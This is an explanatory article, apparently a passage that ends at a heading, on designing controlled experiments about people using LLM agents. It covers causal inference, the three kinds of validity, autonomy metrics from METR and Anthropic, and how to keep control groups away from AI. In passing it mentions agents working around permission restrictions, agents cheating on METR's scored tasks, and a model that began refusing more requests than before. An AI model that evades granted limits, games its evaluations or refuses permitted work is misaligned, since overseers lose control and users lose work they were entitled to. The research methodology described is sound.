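# How to run controlled experiments on people interacting with LLM agents

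## What LLM agents are and what an experiment must control

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An LLM agent is an LLM that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, so that it can take actions as well as answer. Companies now sell agents that write software, book travel and file expenses, and the people who use them have to decide what to hand over and what to check. In a controlled experiment on this kind of work, researchers give some people an agent and others something else, then compare the results. Medicine and economics have used this method for decades, and most of its rules apply here, but an agent is a much less stable treatment than a pill.

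### How an agent carries out a task

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does next. The textbook divides an LLM agent into the model and a "harness", the code that builds the model's prompts, calls the tools and keeps track of progress. The term "scaffold" means much the same but is broader, covering the prompts, tools, memory and code that turn a model into an agent.

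Suppose a person asks an agent to buy two museum tickets for Saturday afternoon, for no more than 40 euros.

1. The person types the instruction. The scaffold adds a list of available tools and any standing rules, for example that the agent must ask before it pays.
2. The model writes a plan: find the museum's website, look up Saturday's entry times, choose one, fill in the form, pay, save the confirmation.
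3. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and an input for it, here the browser and the address of the ticket page. The model does not touch the browser itself. The scaffold runs the call.
4. The result comes back, and the scaffold adds it to the model's next input. The two o'clock entry has sold out. Four o'clock is free, but the museum closes at five.
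5. The model produces the next step in light of that result. It could book four o'clock, look at Sunday, or ask the person.
6. The loop repeats until the model returns a final message instead of a tool call, or needs the person, or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

Step 5 separates an agent from a fixed script. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the same cycle and lists four components behind it: the model, the harness, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs, including the files and websites it can reach. Behaviour depends on all four, so in an experiment "the agent" means all of them together. Adding a rule to ask before paying, for example, creates a different treatment even if the model stays the same.

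### Where a person can enter

The museum task has at least four points where a person can step in, and Magentic-UI, a research interface from Microsoft, has a mechanism for each (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Before the agent starts, the user can edit its plan and must accept it. The ticket buyer could replace a reseller's website with the museum's own at this point. During the task, the user can interrupt, take over the browser, pick a different seat and hand control back. The agent can also stop and ask for approval of a single action, such as a payment. Afterwards, the user can check the result by going through the agent's steps or asking follow-up questions.

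Designers choose which actions need the user's approval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) always requires approval for irreversible actions, such as purchases, but generally not for web searches. Under this rule, the ticket buyer sees one request, at the payment step. More requests do not necessarily mean more oversight. Anthropic observes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, so its coding agent lets them approve a whole plan instead. The right moment for an agent to interrupt is also unknown. Mozannar and colleagues had no reliable signal for tuning their rule, so they developed it through informal use of the system. Their agent interrupts only to ask clarifying questions or after other attempts have failed.

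At each entry point, an experimenter can vary something and record something. What is varied and what is recorded need separate treatment, because a participant who has an approval button may press it without reading. How much the agent does between human decisions reflects its autonomy, which has its own measures.

### Neighbouring research

Three lines of work on agents bear on these experiments, although people are often absent from them.

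Multi-agent frameworks are software that lets several agents divide a task, exchange messages and check each other. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that whether several agents do better than one depends on the task. Decentralised teams did 9.2% better than a single agent on web navigation, but every multi-agent design did 39% to 70% worse on step-by-step planning. How the agents are arranged also matters, even with the model held fixed. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) studied nine frameworks and found that a mismatched communication structure cut successful coordination from above 90% to below 30%.

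Agent evaluation measures how well and how reliably an agent completes tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes doing the same task the same way twice and coping with a reworded instruction.

In generative social simulation, researchers build a group or society of language models and study whether it behaves like a human one. The method descends from agent-based modelling, in which researchers write explicit rules for each simulated person. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) examines whether the newer method solves the older one's problems. For experiments on people interacting with LLM agents, generative simulation is mostly useful for piloting a study with simulated participants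 before real people take part.

### Two outcomes for every participant

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the agent saves people time on the ticket task. Each participant has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the number of minutes the purchase would take with the agent (the treatment condition), and Y(0) is the number it would take without the agent (the control condition). The effect of the agent on that participant is Y(1) − Y(0).

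Nobody can observe that difference, because a participant either has the agent or does not. The statistician Paul Holland called this "the fundamental problem of causal inference" (Athey and Imbens, 2016, *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*). Having the same person do the task twice does not solve it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (Ding, 2023) treats one person at two times as two separate units. In the ticket task, for example, somebody who buys by hand on Monday already knows the website when they buy with the agent on Tuesday.

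An experiment can estimate the average effect over a group, which equals the average of Y(1) minus the average of Y(0). Invented figures for four people show how.

| Participant | Minutes without agent, Y(0) | Minutes with agent, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Ben | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Chloe | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| David | 30 | 15 | −15 |
| Average | 18 | 12 | −6 |

The agent saves six minutes on average and slows nobody down. But if the four people could choose whether to use it, Chloe and David might take it because they find websites hard. They would average 13.5 minutes with the agent, while Ana and Ben would average 11 without it. This comparison would make the agent look 2.5 minutes slower than no agent.

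Random assignment makes people's condition independent of who they are. There are six ways to give the agent to two of these four people, and the resulting differences in means range from −14.5 to +2.5. Their average is exactly −6, the true average effect. The difference in means is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over all possible assignments. The estimate from any single assignment can still be far off, particularly with four participants, and larger samples narrow the spread.

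Ding gives a sharper example of how choosing who gets treated can distort a comparison, using 500 simulated patients with a true average effect of about −0.5. A doctor who knew each patient's effect, and treated only those with an effect of zero or above, would see a difference of +2.17 between treated and untreated patients. If the doctor knew none of the effects and assigned treatment by coin flip, the difference would be −0.55, much closer to the true average.

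Writing Y(1) for Ana implicitly assumes that "with the agent" means one thing and that her time depends on her own condition and nobody else's. The statistician Donald Rubin named these two assumptions together the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA.

If the first half fails, a researcher is doing what *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* calls "comparing different treatments under the same label". Smoking is an example, since the type of cigarette may matter. If the second half fails, one person's outcome can depend on which treatments other people receive. Vaccination is the standard example, because one person's vaccine also protects the neighbours. Athey and Imbens note that N people in two conditions can be assigned in 2 to the power N ways, and in principle each person could have a different outcome under every assignment. With 20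 participants, that is over a million potential outcomes per person.

### Three kinds of validity

Random assignment prevents one kind of error. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed researchers who run experiments on people and AI. Their paper, *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, sorts the ways a study can mislead into three categories.

Construct validity is the extent to which the elements of a study represent the concepts they are meant to represent. If a researcher wants to know whether agents help people buy well but measures only how long each purchase takes, an agent that quickly buys tickets for the wrong date will count as a success. The control condition also has to represent a specific alternative, because "without the agent" could mean using a search engine, calling a phone line or asking a friend.

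Internal validity is the extent to which the assumptions behind a causal claim hold within the study, including the two assumptions in SUTVA. It fails if people in the control condition quietly use their own agent, or if some participants in the treatment condition receive a different agent from the rest.

External validity is the extent to which an internally valid effect holds for other people, settings and outcomes. A finding that students saved six minutes on one museum's website may be weak evidence of how much time pensioners would save on an airline's.

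Researchers disagree about whether internal or external validity comes first. The textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, which Athey and Imbens follow, gives priority to internal validity because a wrong causal claim is not worth generalising. Some economists reject that ranking. Angus Deaton argues that randomised experiments have no special place in a hierarchy of evidence, but concedes that non-experimental results generalise no better. That concession seems to settle most of the practical question, because a weaker causal design does not improve external validity. External validity has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from repeating the experiment in different settings. Athey and Imbens cite seven randomised experiments on small loans to poor households, which had remarkably consistent results. Repetition is harder with LLM agents, because an experiment repeated a year later will probably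 test a different agent on people with another year's practice.

### Why agents strain the assumptions

If a hundred ticket buyers use the same agent, they will not all have the same experience. The agent may book four o'clock for one buyer, go on to Sunday for another, and ask a third what to do. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of computer tasks. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, and about 36% all ten times. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which tested newer agents, results varied between runs on 18% to 46% of repeated tasks, depending on the model. Of 24 tasks that one agent passed at least once in five runs, it passed only 12 every time.

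Those runs used identical instructions, but participants write their own, which adds another source of variation. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote vague instructions to state the conditions for success explicitly, the GPT-5 agent solved 58% of tasks in all three attempts, up from 45%. A participant who types "Saturday afternoon, and we need two hours inside" therefore in effect has a better agent than one who types "Saturday".

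The experiment can still work despite this variation if the researcher defines the treatment as access to a particular agent in a particular set-up, and counts differences between runs as part of that treatment. The difference in means then estimates the average effect over people and over the agent's possible runs. However, the researcher can no longer say that any two participants saw the same behaviour, which is a requirement for studying how people react to one specific mistake.

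Changes by the provider are more damaging, because they may go unannounced. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had designed a study around a public model that could run code and install tools, but the model later began refusing more requests, even though it was nominally the same. Suppose that halfway through the ticket study an update makes the agent stop at the payment page. If the update reaches everyone in the treatment condition at once, and sessions in both conditions run side by side, the comparison is still fair, although it now measures the effect of a system that changed during the study. If some participants have the old version while others have the new one, the treatment is no longer the same for everyone, which violates the first half of SUTVA. It is even worse to run the control condition in the first week and the treatment condition in the second, because any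 change to the agent or the museum's website between those weeks then affects only one condition.

The assumption that participants do not influence one another can also fail. Someone in the control condition can open another company's agent in a second browser tab, which is far easier than obtaining a trial drug. This contamination usually makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. Spillover occurs when, for example, someone in the treatment condition tells a friend in the control condition about a discount the agent found. Agents also let participants affect one another in a less familiar way, by acting on a shared world. If one participant's agent buys the last two tickets for two o'clock, the next participant faces a different task.

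Units can also influence each other when they come from the same person. A researcher might have each participant make ten purchases, some with the agent and some without, and treat every purchase as a separate unit. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) proves that, under simple conditions, this design violates the no-influence assumption, because earlier assignments affect how the same person decides later cases. For example, a buyer who has watched the agent find a discount code will look for one when working alone.

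### From the laboratory to the field

A researcher can protect the assumptions by controlling more of the situation, but the experiment becomes less realistic. *A taxonomy of AI experiments* (Alekseev and Strobel, 2026) divides the range from control to realism into four types of experiment. The types depend first on whether any AI is present, then on whether it was built only for the study, and finally on whether people use it in a controlled environment or its natural one. The ticket task could be run as any of the four.

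| Type | Ticket version | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | People read about an agent that booked the wrong day and state whether they would use it again | Cheap, easy to repeat, open to scenarios nobody could stage | No agent, and choices without consequences |
| Stylized | An agent scripted by the researchers books on a mock website and picks the wrong day at set points | Tight control over what the agent does | An agent unlike those that people use elsewhere |
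| Quasi-natural | People use a commercial agent in a laboratory | A realistic agent, with room for close measurement | Less control over how the agent works |
| Natural | A ticket seller switches on its agent for a random half of its customers | Real purchases, and results the seller can apply directly | Little control, and other researchers can rarely repeat it |

Alekseev and Strobel decline to rank the four, and their examples support that choice. In some finance experiments, researchers told the treatment group that algorithms might be trading in their market, although none were. This design is at the least realistic end of the range, but it isolated the effect of the belief. With real trading algorithms, that effect would have been mixed with the effect of their trades. A natural experiment has the most realistic setting but can still generalise poorly, because it concerns one product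 on one platform. Realism therefore does not guarantee external validity, and a field study's results generalise only to settings like its own.

Longer studies make the trade-off harder. A one-hour supervised session leaves little opportunity for the agent to be updated, or for participants to open another browser tab or discuss the study with a friend. A workplace study lasting several months is closer to how people really use agents, but Paskov and colleagues report that such designs have a higher risk of spillover and contamination.

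A researcher can also write the scaffold for the study and put a commercial model inside it, a compromise that does not quite fit any of the four types. The researcher then controls the plan screen, the approval rule and the record of steps, while the language and problem-solving stay close to what people encounter outside the study. However, the model itself can still change. When one design cannot do everything, Alekseev and Strobel suggest first establishing the effect with a realistic agent, then looking for its cause with a scripted one.

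## Defining and measuring an agent's autonomy

An agent's autonomy is the extent to which it works without human direction, and researchers measure at least three versions of it. Capable autonomy is what the agent could do alone, granted autonomy is what people permit it to do alone, and exercised autonomy is what it actually does alone. In the museum example, the agent may be able to choose the tickets and pay for them alone, but the buyer may permit everything except the payment. The agent may then stop even earlier, while choosing the tickets, to ask whether four o'clock is too late.

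Capable, granted and exercised autonomy can change independently. A better model raises capable autonomy even if every buyer keeps the old settings. A buyer who switches off approval requests raises granted autonomy without making the agent more capable. An agent with full permission exercises little autonomy if it keeps asking questions. An agent can also exercise more autonomy than people have granted by finding a way around a restriction.

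Published scales of autonomy levels do not settle which version of autonomy a study has measured. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites a five-level scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in which the user's role ranges from operator to observer. It also cites Morris and colleagues, who rank AI systems by performance and generality and treat autonomy as a separate choice about deployment. An agent whose user only observes may be very capable, or the user may have stopped checking its work.

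### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the best-known measure of capable autonomy, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long they take humans. The paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

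METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) adds statistical detail from 228 of METR's tasks. The calculation has three steps.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, usually about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the task's human time is 60 minutes, and a fourth who gave up after three hours does not count. For 29% of the tasks METR had no valid timings, so it used an expert's value instead.
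2. METR puts the model in a scaffold, gives it the same task and launches six independent runs. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

The curve has this form, where p is the probability of success, t is the human time in minutes and log is the natural logarithm:

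log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The number a is higher for more capable models, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power a/b. For example, an invented model with a = 4.2 and b = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2 to the power 7, or 128 minutes. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, and the horizon drops to 26 minutes. A model's horizon therefore depends on how much failure the user will accept.

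METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. On the original plot, time horizons doubled every four months, or grew eightfold a year.

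The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

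The same ratio between two horizons can also reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the ratio of horizons a poor basis for choosing a weak and a strong agent for an experiment.

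### What a test without a user leaves out

A model's two-hour "time horizon" describes how difficult a task is for a person. METR explicitly rejects the interpretation that the model works alone for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

An agent may also succeed every time on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. In an experiment with only two or three tasks, this agent could succeed every time or fail every time, depending on which tasks the researchers chose.

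In METR's test, no person clarifies instructions, approves steps, interrupts, or is affected by the result. The tasks make up for this by being self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. The ticket buyer's request is not self-contained, because "Saturday afternoon" leaves out that the family needs two hours inside. The agent will learn this only if it asks or the buyer notices the closing time. Some benchmarks replace the missing person with a simulated user.

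METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when their work was scored as a whole instead of by an automatic test. The difference persists in newer models. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations for the November update, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

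*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style time horizon estimates for matching models. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These ratios deserve caution because Naam derived the METR-style figures from a different capability index, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But a large gap is unsurprising, since METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of paid work.

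A published time horizon therefore cannot replace a trial of the agent on the study's own tasks. An agent that completes a day's worth of programming may still fail to buy two museum tickets, and the researcher needs to find that out before assigning participants to use it.

### Permission and practice in Anthropic's logs

Evidence on granted and exercised autonomy comes mostly from the companies that run the agents. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions from two sources. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the researchers could follow whole sessions. The public API, which other companies use to build on Anthropic's models, covers many more uses, but there the researchers could see only individual tool calls and could not link them into sessions.

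One measure of an agent's autonomy in Claude Code is how long a turn lasts. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile, which rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the finding that Claude Code was "working autonomously for longer" applies to a very small share of its use.

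By default, Claude Code's users approve each action by hand, but they can switch to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching carefully. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough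 help to continue alone. Experimenters therefore need a separate test of whether supervisors catch errors.

The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped, accounting for 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Two agents with the same permissions can therefore exercise different amounts of autonomy because their developers trained them to ask at different points.

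The researchers also used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls made outside Claude Code. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. On a ten-point scale of autonomy, small, well-defined jobs such as restaurant reservations scored 3 to 4, while sorting customer service requests scored above 6. The ticket purchase would probably score close to the restaurant reservations. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled a call as having human involvement when it had none, so 73% is an upper bound. The autonomy scores are better for comparing kinds of action than for judging any one alone.

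### Why turn length is a poor proxy

Turn length depends on how independently an agent works, how fast it works, and how much it has to do. Anthropic has released a mode that generates output 2.5 times faster. If a 45-minute turn consisted entirely of generating output, that mode would cut it to 18 minutes, though the agent would do the same work with the same permissions. Agents that split a job and work in parallel also finish sooner. More ambitious tasks and slow websites lengthen turns. An agent that hangs for 20 minutes on the museum's payment page adds 20 minutes to its turn without getting any work done.

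Counting actions between human messages removes the effect of speed, but it treats large and small actions the same. In the ticket task, opening a page and paying 40 euros would each count as one action. A researcher can also look at who made the decisions, which is closer to what most people mean by autonomy.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do and what counts as finished. Execution decisions concern how to do it, for example which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four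 turns, and Claude took about ten actions per prompt.

Claude took more actions per turn when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

Agents also took more actions per prompt when users had more expertise in the task, about 12 in expert sessions and five in novice ones. Much of that gap seems to reflect other differences between the sessions. After adjustment for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up a five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions per prompt. Over the scale's four steps, that compounds to about 41%, compared with an unadjusted gap of 140%. The expertise ratings also come from the same transcripts and depend partly on how precisely people framed their directions, so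 they are not independent of how the session went.

The June study leaves out sessions in which the agent ran without an interactive user. Those sessions make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and presumably include much of its most autonomous work.

### Why logs cannot show what caused a change

The longest turns got longer in late 2025, but researchers cannot tell why from the logs. People may have trusted the agent more or given it harder tasks. The product or the models may have improved, and the users themselves changed. Anthropic argues that better models cannot be the whole explanation, because turn length rose smoothly and did not jump when a new model came out. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because users may not all switch to a new model, or learn what it can do, on the day it is released, and the published curve is a seven-day average, which smooths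 out jumps.

An average can change when the mix of users changes, even if nobody behaves differently. Suppose new users auto-approve 20% of their sessions and experienced users 40%. With 50 people in each group and equal use, the overall rate is 30%. If 100 more new users join, it falls to 25%. A similar shift may have affected turn length in Claude Code. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the new users contributed to the decline, along with people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

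The link between experience and auto-approval has a similar weakness. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Following the same accounts over time would remove this problem, but the models, the product and the users' projects also changed during those months. Some of the increase may also come from people discovering the setting, since everyone starts with manual approval.

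Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People may have intervened less because the agent had improved, or because they had learned to write better instructions, which would also have raised the success rate.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". It cites METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, against a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes. It warns that the two are not directly comparable, because the first measures human working time and the second measures the agent's running time. A more basic problem is that a model fails about half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. People who check an agent on such tasks may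 be judging its reliability correctly, in which case the gap is not wasted capacity.

An experiment can separate some of these explanations. Suppose a company made auto-approval the default for a random half of its new users. Product updates would affect both halves equally, so a later difference between them would come from the default.

### Groups of agents

Autonomy is harder to attribute when several agents work together. In many multi-agent frameworks, an orchestrator splits the user's request into subtasks and assigns each one to an agent with a role, which usually consists of a prompt and a set of tools. In practice, "message passing" means that one agent's output becomes part of the next agent's input. Under central control, the other agents act only when the orchestrator calls them, while in decentralised designs they can also write to one another.

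*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of this kind, with a planner and four agents for code, mathematics, search and common sense. The planner draws the plan as a graph, with a box for each subtask and an arrow wherever one subtask needs another's output. For the museum tickets, a search agent might find the entry times and prices, a mathematics agent might add up the cost, and a common-sense agent might compare the entry time with the closing time. If the search agent returns last year's opening hours, any agent that relies on them will be working from the wrong information.

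Many existing systems show people only the final answer or a simple list of steps. A system designed by He and colleagues also lets users supervise the process. Users can ask the planner to rewrite the whole plan or a selected part, and can add, delete, merge or split subtasks by hand. Thirteen volunteers from an industrial research laboratory tried this system and a version with fewer controls. The participants combined written feedback with direct edits, weighing effort against control and risk. All of them used LLMs daily or constantly, so ordinary users may behave differently.

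*Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a scale of orchestration for software teams, with a single agent at the low end and several agents working in isolation in the middle. At the high end, an orchestrator works through a queue of tasks and a person steps in only when something fails. The scale measures how much autonomy a team grants its agents, and gives little indication of how often they fail.

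A group of agents can appear to show initiative that it does not have. Suppose an agent in the ticket task objects that a reseller is overcharging, and the group moves to the museum's own website. An observer who sees only the messages may conclude that the agents corrected one another spontaneously. But if someone prompted the objecting agent to find faults in every proposal, the initiative came from that person. Van Duijn and colleagues treat role-based and emergent interaction as separate topics, but the two can look the same to such an observer.

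People may also steer agents while they run, and this can be hard to detect. On Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in early 2026, agents write the posts, but people set the agents up and can tell them what to write. A striking post might reflect a tendency of the model, a personality the owner described in the agent's standing instructions, or a request the owner typed a minute earlier. The text alone is rarely enough to tell which. Timing can help, because an agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and a post in between may mean that somebody prompted it. But an owner can also change the instructions between scheduled posts without affecting their timing.

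Public posts alone are not enough to separate these explanations. A researcher can run a closed copy of the network, log every human message and block new ones after the start, which rules out human steering during the run. The researcher can then run the same agents again with neutral roles or reworded instructions. If a behaviour disappears when the role is removed, it probably came from the prompt. Persistence across many rewordings is better evidence that the behaviour comes from the model or the interaction, although the model may still be imitating online communities from its training data. Each version needs several runs because one early message can change how the whole group behaves.

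### Autonomy as the treatment or as an outcome

Researchers can either set the agent's autonomy or let it vary and record it. They should set it if they want to learn how autonomy affects people or their results. In a study where people use an agent to buy tickets, a random half of the participants might approve every step while the other half approve only the plan, with the same model, tools and tasks. The researchers can then compare how long the purchases take, how many tickets are wrong and how well people can explain what the agent did.

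An agent's permissions determine how much autonomy it is allowed, which may differ from how much it uses. If an agent needs approval only for its plan but stops every few seconds to ask a question, its users may be nearly as involved as those who approve each step. Researchers can check whether autonomy differed between the conditions as intended by recording the number of agent actions per human message in each. If people in both conditions must approve the payment, as safety may require, the experiment tests only the approval of routine steps and cannot show what happens when people stop approving payments.

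To measure how much people hand over to an agent, the researcher should give everyone the same controls and record what they choose. The treatment can then be something else, such as a warning about the agent's error rate or a week of practice. The outcome can be the share of sessions on auto-approval, the share of planning decisions that people keep, or the number of interruptions. It is best to choose the main measure in advance because these measures can conflict, as auto-approvals and interruptions did in Anthropic's data when users gained experience.

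Researchers should not treat choices recorded in this way as conditions they assigned. If participants who chose auto-approval bought more wrong tickets, the reason may be that they were less careful or that their tasks looked easier, rather than auto-approval itself. The same problem arises when Chloe and David decide for themselves whether to use the agent.

A compromise is to randomise the default and let people change it. Suppose that making auto-approval the default raises the share of participants who use it from 20% to 70%, and the share with wrong tickets from 10% to 15%. The five-point rise in wrong tickets is the effect of the default. Dividing it by 0.5, the rise in use, gives ten points, which estimates the effect of auto-approval on people who would keep whichever default they were given. This estimate is valid only if nobody would reject whichever default they were given, and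 if the default affects mistakes only by changing whether people use auto-approval. The second condition could easily fail, because people may take the default as a sign that the company trusts the agent, and so check its work less even when they switch approvals back on.

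## Comparing people who have an agent with people who do not

In a trial of default settings, every participant has an agent. To measure the effect of having an agent, a researcher needs a second group without one and must decide what that group uses instead. Researchers call this effect uplift, the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes relative to a stated control condition.

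### What the control group gets

These invented figures for the ticket task show how much the agent's measured effect depends on the control condition. People with the agent average 12 minutes in every row, and only the control group's tools change.

| What the control group uses | Average minutes | Minutes the agent saves |
|---|---|---|
| The museum's phone line | 25 | 13 |
| A browser and a search engine | 18 | 6 |
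| The same browser, falsely labelled "AI-assisted" | 17 | 5 |
| An older chatbot that finds the right page but cannot book | 14 | 2 |
| A human assistant who does the booking | 9 | −3 |

A museum considering closing its phone line needs the 13-minute figure, and a company that already runs the chatbot needs the two-minute figure. The falsely labelled browser is a sham AI, used to measure how much of the gain comes from believing that an AI is helping. If the control group is given nothing, people fall back on whatever they already use, which may include an agent of their own.

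The same people's scores can suggest that an LLM helped them greatly or that they made its results worse, depending on the comparison. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for hard biology problems. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who used only the internet on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang had expert scores. But LLMs working alone often beat the assisted novices.

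Researchers can randomly assign novices to two groups and compare them, but they cannot randomly assign people to be experts. Paskov and colleagues therefore distinguish the control condition, which identifies a causal effect within the study, from a baseline, such as the experts' scores, which puts the size of that effect in context.

Experimenters need to define even "no AI". One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before AI assistants, so an assistant's uplift depends on which tools the control group keeps. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, banned LLM-based autocomplete but allowed older kinds. They also allowed search engines, which sometimes use AI. If search engines add more AI, anyone who repeats the trial under the same rule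 will measure less uplift, even with an identical agent.

The treatment group should normally keep everything that the control group has. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave one group of laboratory novices the internet and the other the internet plus LLMs. If the second group had lost its search engine, the trial would have measured the effect of replacing search with LLMs, and a poor result could have come from the loss of search.

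### Keeping the control group away from AI

Participants assigned to the control condition have to stay in it. Paskov and colleagues spoke to 16 researchers about 16 studies, whose samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If a study splits 110 people evenly into two groups, five people who secretly use AI make up 9% of the control group.

The interviewees suggest giving participants restricted laptops and blocking AI sites on the network. Hong and colleagues did both for 153 participants, who worked through 39 four-hour sessions on study Chromebooks. The control group could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, but could not post on the forums. The researchers also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend. These restrictions applied only in the laboratory, not at home in the evenings. In an exit survey, four of the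 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI to help them study.

Admissions like these give only a minimum for the amount of cheating. To get more admissions, some of the interviewees offer an amnesty after the study, so participants can admit to cheating without losing their payment. Others monitor what participants do. Becker and colleagues checked 54 screen recordings and found cheating in three.

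Excluding control participants who broke the rules by using AI can bias the comparison, because they may well be the people who find the task hardest. If so, the control group loses some of its weakest members while the treatment group keeps all of its own, and the agent looks less useful than it is. It is safer to analyse everyone first and exclude the rule-breakers only as a check. Hong and colleagues repeated their analysis without the four and reached the same conclusions.

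Paying participants a bonus for good work imitates real-life motivation, but Paskov and colleagues note that it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Researchers can instead pay participants for following the rules, which works only if they can detect violations.

Blocking sites does not prevent spillover between the two groups. To prevent it, the interviewees suggest bringing the groups in at different times or recruiting people who are unlikely to know each other. Both are hard to do in a school or an office, where people regularly share tips.

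### METR's first trial

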